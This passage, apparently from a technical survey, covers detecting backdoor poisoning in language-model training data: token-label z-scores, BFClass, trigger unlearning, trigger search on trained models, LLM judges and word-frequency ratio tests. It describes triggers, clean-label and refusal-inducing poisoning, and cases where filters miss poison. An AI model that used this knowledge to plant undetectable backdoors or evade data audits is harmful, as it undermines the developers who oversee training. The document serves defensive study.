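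The middle rows call for some caution because He et al. report the same miss and false-alarm rates for SST-2 as for QNLI at 5%, and again at 10%. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

False alarms did not fall steadily as poisoning increased either. On SST-2 they were 18.7% at 1% poisoning, 0.1% at 5% and 26.5% at 20%. Such jumps could occur when one common word crosses the cut-off and thousands of clean examples containing it are flagged.

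### Narrowing the list of candidates

Counting labels for every word in the vocabulary flags many harmless words. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by first using a language model, ELECTRA, to propose candidate triggers. ELECTRA is pretrained to detect which words in a sentence another model has replaced, and an inserted trigger is similarly foreign to the original sentence.

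Li and colleagues use ELECTRA to find the most suspicious token in each training example. For each label, they count how often each token was the most suspicious and compare the highest count with a cut-off. The cut-off is based on their experimental estimate of how many poisoned examples a trigger needs for an attack to succeed 90% of the time, which is higher for words that are already common. If the estimate is right, a word whose count is below the cut-off cannot be a working trigger.

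This cut-off is an estimate of how strongly a word must be linked to a label to create a backdoor, which a z-score threshold is not. In the film reviews, "young" was the most suspicious word in 393 reviews with the same label, above its cut-off of 251, and it was a trigger. The count for "the" was 713, below its cut-off of 3,679.

The last step removes poisoned examples without discarding every review that contains "young". It removes a review if "young" was the most suspicious token in it. For other reviews containing the word, a model trained on the poisoned data classifies the text with and without "young", and the step removes the review only if the predicted label changes.

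Li and colleagues tested BFClass on three review datasets with ordinary words as triggers. Each attack used five trigger words and poisoned 5% of the data in total. BFClass found every trigger and flagged no harmless words. It removed 95.0% to 96.9% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell from above 90% to between 10.6% and 16.2%. The rate for models trained on only the clean examples was between 9.2% and 17.0%, so BFClass effectively disabled the backdoor even though some poisoned examples remained.

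When Li and colleagues skipped the language model, ELECTRA, and applied the same cut-off to label counts for the whole vocabulary, they still found all the triggers. But fewer than 2% of the flagged words were triggers, which means around 300 to 400 flagged words for five triggers. On the Yelp reviews, the resulting deletions lowered the classifier's score on clean data from 50.1% to 38.6%. Much of BFClass's precision therefore came from ELECTRA, which probably makes it weaker against triggers that fit naturally into their sentences. Li and colleagues tested only single-word triggers. The cut-off also has to be re-estimated for each kind of model by running attacks on it.

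Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, used the model itself to confirm suspected triggers. They first listed every word, phrase, sentence structure and style that occurred in more than 0.5% of the examples, regardless of label. For SST-2, this reduced 15,104 words to 368. They then trained a model on the suspect data and added each candidate to examples that lacked it. If the model's predictions for at least 85% of these examples switched to the same label, they treated the candidate as a trigger and discarded every example containing it.

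Across three datasets and four attacks on BERT, the method reduced average attack success from 93.4% to 11.2%, while accuracy fell by less than one point. It also worked when only 0.85% of the training data was poisoned, reducing attack success from 89.5% to 10.5%. Its main weakness is that it only tests words above a frequency threshold. In a collection of a million examples, a word would have to occur in more than 5,000 of them to be tested.

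### Trigger tokens in larger models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly looked for trigger tokens in what a model has learned. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) train only the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) on the suspect data, then rank tokens by how far their embeddings move. They repeat the ranking in further rounds with a simplified model.

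Like the z-score, the movement of a token's embedding reflects the token's link to a label and not just its frequency. When Jiang and colleagues inserted a trigger into 10% of the examples but left the labels unchanged, its embedding moved much less than when they also changed the labels. However, the method flags a fixed share of the vocabulary, so it will flag some tokens even in clean data.

Jiang and colleagues' method replaces the most-changed parts of each flagged embedding with values from a blank filler token, then briefly retrains the model on clean data. Because the method doesn't delete any examples, they report attack success but no miss rate, and their results cannot show whether embeddings find poisoned examples better than counts do.

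The method worked well for disabling backdoors. On BERT, it cut the attack success rate to 6% or less for inserted words and sentences on all three datasets. Backdoors triggered by sentence structure were again harder to disable, with a success rate of 37.4% remaining on AG News. On the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2, with 10% of SST-2 poisoned, the rate fell to 5.2% for a fixed sentence and 22.1% for sentence structure. In a test with only 0.7% of SST-2 poisoned, the method cut the rate from 92.4% to 7.4%, while the best of six other defences left it at 38.3%. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the method works on more advanced language models.

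*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that DAN, an older detector, can transfer badly to other models. With rare-word triggers on SST-2 and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, DAN missed 40.7% of triggered inputs on BERT, but 88.8% on a LLaMA model with three billion parameters and 87.6% on a Qwen model of the same size.

Their own detector, which also uses internal representations, missed 32.1% of poisoned inputs on LLaMA. They then retrained the model to move away from its earlier answers on the inputs they had flagged, and attack success fell to 1.4%. This is the reverse of the AG News case. If developers filter data before training, the model can still learn the backdoor from any poisoned example they miss. Retraining a finished model instead uses the examples they catch to train it out of the behaviour, so catching two thirds can be enough.

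A very low attack success rate may not mean that the backdoor is gone, however. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that a common form of unlearning often leaves the trigger active but moves its effect to a different label. Hu, Ding and colleagues report a 0.00% success rate for the fixed sentence on LLaMA, although that model was wrong on about 10% of clean reviews. If the trigger had no effect, some of those ordinary mistakes should have counted as attack successes. The trigger may now be pushing the model's predictions towards the other label.

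Auditors who have only the finished model can try tokens on it one by one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with one to 70 billion parameters. They added each of some 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This ranking recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, while three more sophisticated search methods never did. However, they had put the planted trigger among the candidates. An auditor could be sure of including a single-token trigger such as "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but a phrase of several words has far too many possible combinations to try.

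*CSO-LLM* builds phrases one token at a time. It recovered "mb" from all ten poisoned copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, both with flipped labels and with clean labels. The search is slow, taking about 23 hours per model even for a version with 0.6 billion parameters. An auditor who also has the training data could shorten the search considerably by trying the tokens and phrases with the highest counts first.

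### Where the 2023 figures no longer represent practice

The miss rates that He and colleagues report for token counts depend on the data and the cut-off, so they would be the same if a much larger model were trained on the filtered examples today. The attack success rates they report are specific to BERT and RoBERTa, and differ enough between the two that they shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models.

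The amount of poison is also larger than in more recent threats, such as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. Many researchers have nevertheless kept the old rate. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) poisons 20% of a set of 52,000 instructions, or about 10,400, and Hu, Ding and colleagues also use 20%. Detection results at such rates are weak evidence that a method would work against an attacker who can plant only a few hundred examples.

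More importantly, most current training data has no label column. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) describes many classifier defences as impractical for models that write text, because they rely on a short list of class scores. Token counting does not use the model's scores, but it needs derived labels when the data is free text.

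Researchers who filter data for such models have mostly turned to other signals. *GradSentry* (2026) uses gradients, the adjustments that each example would make to the model, and its comparison includes no rival method that tests words against labels. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses a language model to read the dataset and flag examples that look poisoned.

These newer signals can also fail. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a filter for removing the examples that are hardest for a model to fit. The attack poisoned 1% of 10,000 training examples to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama model refuse certain requests. Discarding the hardest half of the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as discarding half at random. This is probably because the model could already refuse requests, which made the poisoned examples easy to learn.

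## Telling planted associations from natural ones

After the audit flags a token, someone has to decide whether an attacker planted its link to the label or the link comes from the way people write. A high z-score isn't enough to tell, because many harmless words have one too.

### Whether an innocent word should predict the label

Gardner and colleagues define a "competency problem" as a task in which no single word gives any information about the label. They argue that language understanding is such a task, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. On this view, even the word "amazing" should not by itself indicate whether a film review is positive.

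Gardner and colleagues accept that people who write "amazing" usually liked the film. They say this correlation is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but misleading for testing whether a machine understands how people express an opinion. Their premise is therefore a standard for designing good tests of understanding. It does not accurately describe ordinary data, and an auditor needs a premise that does.

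Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations between words and labels alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" probably doesn't. This is because "amazing" helps determine the label, while "pizza" is only correlated with it.

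Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show how rarely words would be split evenly between positive and negative reviews. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and writers negate one sentence in ten, as in "the pizza wasn't great". Then 90% of the sentences containing "great" are positive. The share falls to 50% only if writers negate exactly half of their sentences. For "pizza" to be neutral too, reviewers would have to like pizza exactly as much as other food. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, and real language will almost never meet them all.

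A dataset in which no word or phrase predicts a label might be useless. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example of four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so counting single words reveals no association, but every pair of words still predicts its label. Balancing the pairs as well would leave a model with nothing to learn.

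Eisenstein's replacement test can shorten an auditor's list by ruling out words like "amazing", whose meaning explains the label. It can't rule out "pizza" or distinguish it from "mb", since removing either word leaves the correct label unchanged.

*CSO-LLM* applies a related idea to a trained model. In the sentiment model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the token "seriously" ranked only 830th of about 30,000 by how strongly it pushed reviews towards "positive". The poisoned model rated "seriously" on its own as positive with a probability of at least 0.98, so excluding every positive-sounding token would have excluded it too. The method penalises tokens that change the model's internal state in the direction of ordinary positive reviews. With that penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and words such as "effectively" dropped by hundreds or thousands of places. This is one token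 in one small model, but it suggests that a trigger can produce the same label as words of praise while changing the model's internal state differently.

### What the test flags in ordinary data

SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowd workers each saw one sentence and wrote three more, one for each label. The workers' habits left clues in what they wrote, so a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

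When Gardner and colleagues ran their test on SNLI, a very large number of words exceeded the strict Bonferroni cut-off for 28,000 words. Some were obvious, such as "nobody", which almost always goes with contradiction. But "for" and "to" had the two highest scores for "neutral", and "there" had the highest for implication. These words are only slightly associated with a label, but they are so common that chance cannot explain the association.

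Nobody is known to have poisoned SNLI, so an auditor looking for backdoors would have to count all of these associations as false alarms. The false-alarm rates from experiments with planted poison don't show how many to expect here, because He and colleagues set their cut-off far above the level needed to rule out chance.

Models do learn these weak links. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it one word at a time. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than the low-scoring words did. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers admit, and the effect is far weaker than a working trigger's. Still, an ordinary word can push a model towards a label in the same way as a planted one.

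### Why more data makes harmless words look worse

The model of biased collection described earlier, in which collectors reject a fraction r of the examples that pair a word with the "wrong" label, explains where such links come from. If "positive" is the favoured label, then for every 100 positive examples with the word the dataset receives 100(1 − r) negative ones. The positive share is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

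Gardner and colleagues use this model because its results resemble the effects of priming, habit and word choice. They don't suggest that people build datasets this way.

Putting this share into the z-score formula with balanced labels gives a typical score of r√n/(2 − r), where n is the number of examples containing the word. The table shows how many examples a word needs before its typical score reaches the cut-off of 4.96.

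| Rejection probability r | Share with the favoured label | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 69 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | about 2,000 |
| 0.04 | 51.0% | about 59,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | about 974,000 |

Dataset size has the same effect in SNLI. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random 24% of the data, far fewer words exceeded the cut-off.

Adding clean data doesn't raise a planted trigger's z-score in the same way. Suppose an attacker plants 250 examples, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the trigger occurs nowhere else. With balanced labels, its z-score is about 15.8 regardless of the corpus size. A word with an 80% share passes that score after about 700 examples, and a word with a 51% share after about 600,000. The trigger therefore falls in a list ranked by z-score as the corpus grows. An auditor who treated the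 most significant token as the most likely trigger would do worse with more data.

### Whether any test could separate them

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no statistic can tell planted associations from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered data tended to classify pictures of people wearing hats as cats. Yet every altered picture was a plausible picture of a cat with a correct label, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged.

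They also found that adding a tennis ball to an image made an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", whatever else the image showed, even though nobody had planted this trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise reports small patches that act as backdoors in image models trained only on clean data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, written at the end of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and say they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

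Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much a model's output on examples with the feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

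They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, by training 100,000 models on random parts of the data for each of eight attack set-ups. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of the images (20% in one set-up) and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%. The assumption failed at first in one set-up, where 5% of the images were poisoned, because half the dataset already held so many poisoned images that adding more changed nothing. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training on smaller parts of the data fixed this.

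Strength in this sense avoids the problem with the z-score, because a word doesn't become stronger merely by being common. But few developers could train 100,000 models to audit one dataset, and training that many large language models is infeasible.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) reaches a negative result by a different argument. A detector has to decide whether all N training examples come from a clean distribution P0 or a fraction γ of them come from some other distribution Pb. The detector is given the exact P0 but not Pb, and it has to achieve its error rate on every pair of distributions that differ by at least a set amount.

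If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. If it is finite, the training set has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. To guarantee an error rate of 10% when P0 and Pb barely overlap, a detector for CIFAR-10 would need more than 10^3,697 images. By the same formula, a detector for ten-word reviews with a 28,000-word vocabulary would need about 10^21 reviews.

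Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is very small. Counting a single token meets this condition because it reduces every review to four possibilities, with the token present or absent and the label positive or negative. If 2% of the data is poisoned with "mb", their condition guarantees an error rate below 10% once there are about 88,000 reviews. However, the auditor has to know how often the token occurs with each label in clean data, and clean negative reviews must almost never contain it, which is true of "mb" but not of "film". The guarantee also doesn't cover an attack that leaves those four counts unchanged.

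### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) seems to prove the opposite. Its Conformal Separability Test uses conformal prediction, which lists all the labels that are plausible for an input at a chosen confidence level. The test makes two lists for the same input, one based on a dataset known to be clean and one based on the suspect dataset.

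For an ordinary input, the suspect and clean lists should overlap. If the input contains a working trigger, the suspect list contains only the target label and the clean list lacks it, so the lists don't overlap. At 95% confidence, two independent clean datasets would produce lists with no overlap at most 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²).

In image experiments with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the test missed 1.2% of triggered images and flagged 1.6% of clean ones. When only 0.002% was poisoned, the test missed 48% of triggered images, and the attack still succeeded 69% of the time.

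The proof assumes that the auditor has a clean dataset whose examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also assumes that the attack alters existing examples and succeeds in changing the model's answer on the input under test. Esfandiari and colleagues leave for later work the kind of poisoning most like a natural association, in which someone adds examples to create a spurious correlation.

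These results are compatible because they concern auditors with different information. Khaddaj and colleagues consider an auditor who knows nothing about clean data. Esfandiari and colleagues give the auditor a clean dataset, which removes the tennis-ball problem because a natural shortcut would appear in both datasets, so the two lists would still overlap. The detector that Pichler and colleagues study is given even more information about clean data, but it must work for every possible Pb, including ones that hardly affect a model, and it never receives an input known to contain the trigger.

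Most of the useful information comes from clean reference data. Recent detectors also rely on such data. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images, assumes a small set of labelled clean examples and describes this as common practice. An auditor of text can check whether a flagged word is associated with the same label in a clean reference corpus. If 80% of the examples containing "great" are labelled positive in both the training data and the reference corpus, an attacker probably didn't plant the association.

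A difference between the audited dataset and the reference corpus is weaker evidence of planting, because it can have an innocent cause. For example, reviews of a product newer than the reference corpus will contain a new name with its own pattern of labels.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a kettle has a faulty lid, and its name occurs in 60 reviews, all negative. With balanced labels, the name's z-score is 7.7, well above the cut-off, and its share is 100%, the same as for "mb". The replacement test doesn't help either, because a complaint about the lid would still be a complaint with another kettle's name in it.

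Reading the reviews gives better evidence. Honest complaints would describe the same fault in different words, come from many buyers and carry labels that fit the text. If someone had flipped the labels on favourable reviews, a reader would notice at once. A clean-label attacker who added the name to real complaints about other kettles would be harder to catch, but some of those complaints might describe parts that the named kettle doesn't have.

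Even if every complaint is honest, the model may learn to treat the kettle's name itself as negative and keep misclassifying reviews after the manufacturer has fixed the lid. A rival could also exploit the link by mentioning the name, just as anyone can exploit the tennis ball.

Suppose one annotator begins 300 contradictions in a dataset like SNLI with "Contrariwise", a word that nobody else uses. Its z-score is about 24.5. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) shows that such personal habits affect model accuracy. In OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions, one annotator wrote 24% of the examples. Adding the annotator's identity to a model's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. Models tested on annotators absent from the training data were up to 23 points less accurate than on a random split.

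The annotator's template is harder to rule out as a backdoor than the kettle. All 300 examples come from one person, repeat one unusual word and have correct labels, and clean-label poison from a single contributor would look the same. The annotator's other work may help, for instance if it contains similar templates for the other labels. Otherwise, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether the person was lazy or malicious.

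### Following up a flagged token

The easiest check is provenance, which covers who supplied the examples, when they arrived and which websites or accounts they came from. Gardner and colleagues point out that independent personal habits tend to cancel out as the number of annotators grows, while shared habits do not. If the word "nobody" is associated with the label "contradiction" in the work of hundreds of people, the association almost certainly comes from a shared habit. If an association disappears when the auditor leaves out one source, that source needs a closer look. An attacker with several accounts can make one source look like many, so a wide spread of accounts is reassuring only if the accounts are independent.

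Next, someone should relabel a sample of the examples, ideally without seeing the original labels. Frequent disagreement with the original labels suggests label flipping or careless labeling. The person relabeling can also check whether the token makes sense in context, as "nobody" usually will and "mb" won't.

Software can check more labels than a person can, but it shouldn't learn from the labels it is checking. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, showed this with an attack that flips 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and changes no images. They compared each image's label with those of its most similar images. When they measured similarity with a model trained on the poisoned labels, the check ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 54.6% of the time, hardly better than chance. With a public image model that had never seen the labels, the figure was 96.7%.

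The most direct evidence comes from retraining. The auditor trains one model on all the data and another without the examples that pair the token with the suspect label, then inserts the token into clean test inputs that should receive a different label. If the first model switches to the suspect label and the second doesn't, the removed examples caused the effect. The auditor also trains a third model, after removing the same number of random examples with that label, to check whether merely losing data made the difference.

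Retraining also shows whether removing the examples was enough. The Confident Learning method had a better detection score than Dey and Islam's audit on two of the four pairs of classes they attacked. But on one pair, dogs and cats, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often on a model retrained after Confident Learning's removals as on one retrained after the audit's.

The size of the effect is some evidence of its cause. Ordinary words moved the SNLI model by several percentage points, while a successful backdoor changes nearly every answer. But the kettle's name might also have a large effect, so retraining shows how dangerous a link is but not who created it.

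Examples confirmed as poisoned could also help an auditor whose flagged token is only part of a more complicated trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can teach a model a trigger rule through labelled examples alone, a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can learn the same rule. The proof concerns reconstructing a trigger, which Kaneko distinguishes from discovering that a backdoor exists.

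Deleting every example that contains a natural but harmful link may be a poor remedy. Gardner and colleagues warn that for a word like "nobody", this could remove the word from the data almost entirely. The alternative is to add edited examples in which the word occurs with other labels. Their analysis suggests that these edits should change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions where the edits came close to that rate, almost no words in the edited questions exceeded the cut-off. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edited reviews were as uneven as the originals.

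## Deciding which outputs are unusual when there are no labels

Every test described so far needs a label for each example, but chat responses and web pages have none. The auditor can use a rule or a language model to assign labels, then count tokens as before. The auditor can also ignore the outputs and compare how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in clean data. A third option is to score every text for quality, without counting tokens.

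### Deriving a label from free text

The simplest derived label comes from a rule. In the chat data that Souly and colleagues poisoned, clean responses refuse harmful requests and poisoned ones comply. A rule could label a response "refuses" if it opens with a phrase such as "I can't help with". Such a rule is easy to understand, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. A classifier or a language model acting as a judge handles varied wording better, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

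The auditor can use several definitions of "unusual" in the same audit, with labels such as "complies with a harmful request", "contains a web address" and "switches language". Testing 28,000 tokens against 20 derived labels takes 560,000 tests, which raises the Bonferroni cut-off only from 4.96 to about 5.5. Running the judge over the data takes most of the compute.

A judge works much better if it knows what to look for. *Phantom Transfer* gave a GPT-5 judge the description and codebook of an attack that hides information in harmless-looking answers. The judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. An auditor rarely has such a description, so the paper also tested a judge that first writes its own. It reads up to 1,000 random examples and lists suspicious themes, then goes through the whole dataset and flags whatever matches them. The first stage can fail if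 poison is rare. If 50 of 52,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 38% of the time.

### How the judge's mistakes enter the test

Suppose a trigger occurs in 50 examples, all with poisoned outputs. A judge flags 60% of those outputs and 5% of all outputs in the data. The flagged share for the trigger is p̂ = 0.60, the base rate is p0 = 0.05, and the z-score is

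z = (0.60 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95/50) ≈ 18

The judge missed 20 of the 50 poisoned outputs, which would make it a poor filter. But it flagged 30 where chance would give two or three, and that is far more evidence than the audit needs. If the judge flagged only 6% of the trigger's outputs, or three out of 50, z would be about 0.3, and an unrelated token would have at least three flagged outputs 46% of the time.

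If s is the share of poisoned outputs that the judge flags and f the share of ordinary ones, and poison is rare, then z is roughly

(s − f)√n / √(f(1 − f))

where n is the number of examples containing the trigger. The signal depends on the difference between the two rates. With s = 60% and f = 5%, eight flagged outputs out of 13 would pass an exact test at the corrected level for 28,000 tokens. With a judge that flagged every poisoned output and the same 5% of the rest, five occurrences would be enough. A better judge therefore saves the auditor only a few occurrences. But when s is 6%, the trigger would have to occur in about 11,700 examples to reach a z-score of 4.96, and when s equals f, no number is enough.

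Zhang and colleagues measured how far real language-model judges disagree with people. Three annotators checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds bad text and code to AI crawlers, for defects such as nonexistent functions, false claims and broken logic. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels. The paper's published rates allow a rough calculation of s and f for each model. The last column below uses these estimates for an imaginary trigger that occurs in 50 defective documents, in a corpus where almost everything else is sound.

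| Judge | Defective documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | z-score of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 18% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 31% | 7.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 45% | 24% | 3.5 |

Two of these mediocre judges would easily reveal the trigger. With the weakest, the trigger would fall below the cut-off and would need about 100 occurrences instead of 50 to reach it. An auditor also can't assess a judge from its overall flagging rate. GPT-5.4-mini found defects in 64.6% of the documents, close to the annotators' 68.0%, but some of the documents it flagged were ones the annotators had not. Estimating s and f separately requires a sample with human labels.

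The formula is also valid only if false alarms are unrelated to the words in the examples, which is unlikely with a real judge. A judge that is oversensitive to violence might flag 30% of responses to prompts containing "weapon". If there are 400 such prompts, the word gets a z-score of about 23 and ranks above the trigger. This is the same problem as natural associations, except that the association comes from the judge's bias instead of the writers' habits. If the auditor has clean data, running the same judge on it would show that "weapon" scores highly there too.

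A judge that is given both the prompt and the response may flag an example just because the prompt contains a strange word, in which case the count shows only that the judge flags strange words. But a judge given only the response can't tell whether a set of instructions answers a harmful request or an innocent one. One way to avoid both problems is to delete the candidate token from the prompt before giving the judge the pair.

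### A judge that cannot see the behaviour

Sometimes s does equal f. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied poison that makes a model reveal questions that other contributors submitted to its training data. The attack used pairs in which someone asks for a question on a certain topic and the response supplies one. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and had a language model judge each pair on relevance to the task, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards.

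The judge flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of what it flagged was poisoned. These figures imply that it flagged just under 5% of the clean examples, so it did no better than chance. This is understandable, since answering a request for a mathematics question with a mathematics question breaks none of the judge's criteria. Counting which tokens appear in the examples this judge flagged would have found nothing, however often the attacker repeated the same wording.

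A different label would probably have worked. In a dataset where nearly all responses are solutions, a response that is a question is unusual, and a simple rule could mark it. CVDD, one of the anomaly detectors in the same study, also did better. It learns what normal text looks like, and given only the responses, it flagged 38.8% of the poisoned examples with a cut-off that flagged 2% of the data. Furukawa and Oprea reasonably conclude that it is a poor filter because it misses most of the poison, but it could still be good enough as a source of derived labels. If a word occurred in 50 poisoned examples and nowhere else, and 38.8% of their outputs were flagged, it would have a z-score of about 19.

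### Comparing word frequencies with a reference corpus

An auditor who has no idea what the unusual output might be can leave outputs out of the test. *Phantom Transfer* includes a test of this kind, which looks for words that are more frequent in the suspect data than in a reference corpus. It converts the text to lower case, splits it at spaces and divides each word's count by the total number of words to get its frequency f. The score is

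ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / (f(w, reference) + λ/|reference|)

where |reference| is the size of the reference corpus and λ is 1. Without the added term, every word missing from the reference would have an infinite ratio. With size measured in words, the term has the effect of pretending that each word occurs in the reference one more time than it does.

If both datasets contain a million words, a trigger that occurs 50 times in the suspect data and never in the reference has a ratio of 50. "The" has a ratio of about 1, and so does a surname that occurs once in the suspect data and never in the reference. The smoothing therefore keeps most one-off words out of the results. But like PMI, the ratio has a weakness: it measures strength without allowing for chance. A name that occurs 4 times in the suspect data and never in the reference has a ratio of 4, and so does a word that occurs 400 times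 in the suspect data and 99 times in the reference, although the evidence for the word is much stronger.

The test also needs a threshold, and the researchers set it by experiment:

1. Take a clean calibration dataset and compute the ratio of each of its words against the reference.
2. Try the thresholds 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, each 10% higher than the last.
3. At each threshold, find the share of calibration examples that contain at least one word at or above it.
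4. Use the lowest threshold at which this share is no more than 5%.

The audit then removes every suspect example that contains a word above the threshold. In the basic version, the reference is Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses, and the calibration data is Dolly, a similar collection. So the threshold allows for about as much difference in vocabulary as there is between two ordinary instruction datasets. If the suspect data differs from Alpaca more than Dolly does, perhaps because it contains more code, the false-alarm rate can exceed 5%. The rate was 3.6% on clean data that the researchers generated themselves.

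They checked the test and the language-model judge on poison from earlier research before trying them on their own attack. Each cell below shows the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | Word-frequency ratio | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" trigger | 0% / 0.0% | 0% / 6.0% |
| Hitler persona | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the first dataset, the poisoned examples contain the made-up word "BadMagick". This is the easiest case, because the word is repeated and ordinary text doesn't contain it. The ratio test found every poisoned example with no false alarms. The judge also found them all, but it flagged some examples that had misaligned content and no trigger. Whether those count as false alarms depends on what the auditor is looking for.

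The other two datasets come from research on how narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. One teaches a model facts about Hitler, after which the model adopts his persona. The researchers gave the defences unrealistic help on both datasets. The ratio test used the same dataset without the poison as its reference, and the judge received a description of the attack. Even so, the ratio test missed every poisoned example in the dishes dataset.

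*Phantom Transfer* does not explain the difference, but the way the researchers made the clean references suggests a reason. They removed poison using rules based on features "like answer tags and dates". A tag is the same string in every example, so its count grows with the amount of poison, while the clean reference has none. Dates vary, and if each poisoned example has a different one, splitting at spaces produces many rare tokens, each with a ratio near 1. Dish names also vary, and they are ordinary words. The combination of certain dates with certain dishes probably marks the poison, but a test that scores words separately and ignores the response cannot measure that combination.

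The token-label test might find this link if an auditor labeled each response by the cuisine it mentions, split dates into day, month and year, and counted which parts go with which cuisine. But the auditor would have to think of using cuisine as a label. The ratio test's main advantage is that it requires no such guess, and it also takes very little compute. However, it requires a clean reference corpus, and it failed on the *Phantom Transfer* attack itself, which hides a preference in data without any telltale word.

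Once a model exists, an auditor can make the same comparison on its outputs. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) samples equal numbers of responses from a fine-tuned model and its base model, using the same prompts and settings. It then looks for runs of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses and are absent from the base model's. It ranks them by TF-IDF, a standard score that rises with a phrase's frequency within a response and falls with the number of responses that contain it. A slogan or product name added by poisoning should rank near the top. An auditor could then use that phrase as a derived label and count which tokens occur with it in the training data. This loses the advantage of auditing before training, but the auditor no longer has to guess what the unusual output is.

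### Quality and perplexity scores

Developers already score training text for quality, so it is tempting to rely on those scores to find poison. Some come from simple rules about a text's form, and some from classifiers trained on examples of good and bad pages. Perplexity comes from a language model and measures how hard the text is to predict. For a text of L tokens it is

exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

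A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Garbled text usually has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

These scores can catch poison that is visibly garbled. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted texts that an optimisation procedure had assembled from unrelated word fragments. Fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens were enough to teach a model a secret response that appeared nowhere in the data. A public quality classifier rated all of the planted texts as low quality. *Winter Soldier* also recommends a perplexity filter and reports an average of 8.6 for the planted texts, but it gives no figure for clean text, so it is hard to tell how well that filter would separate the two. The quality classifier is useful because it doesn't depend on repetition and can flag a single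 garbled document.

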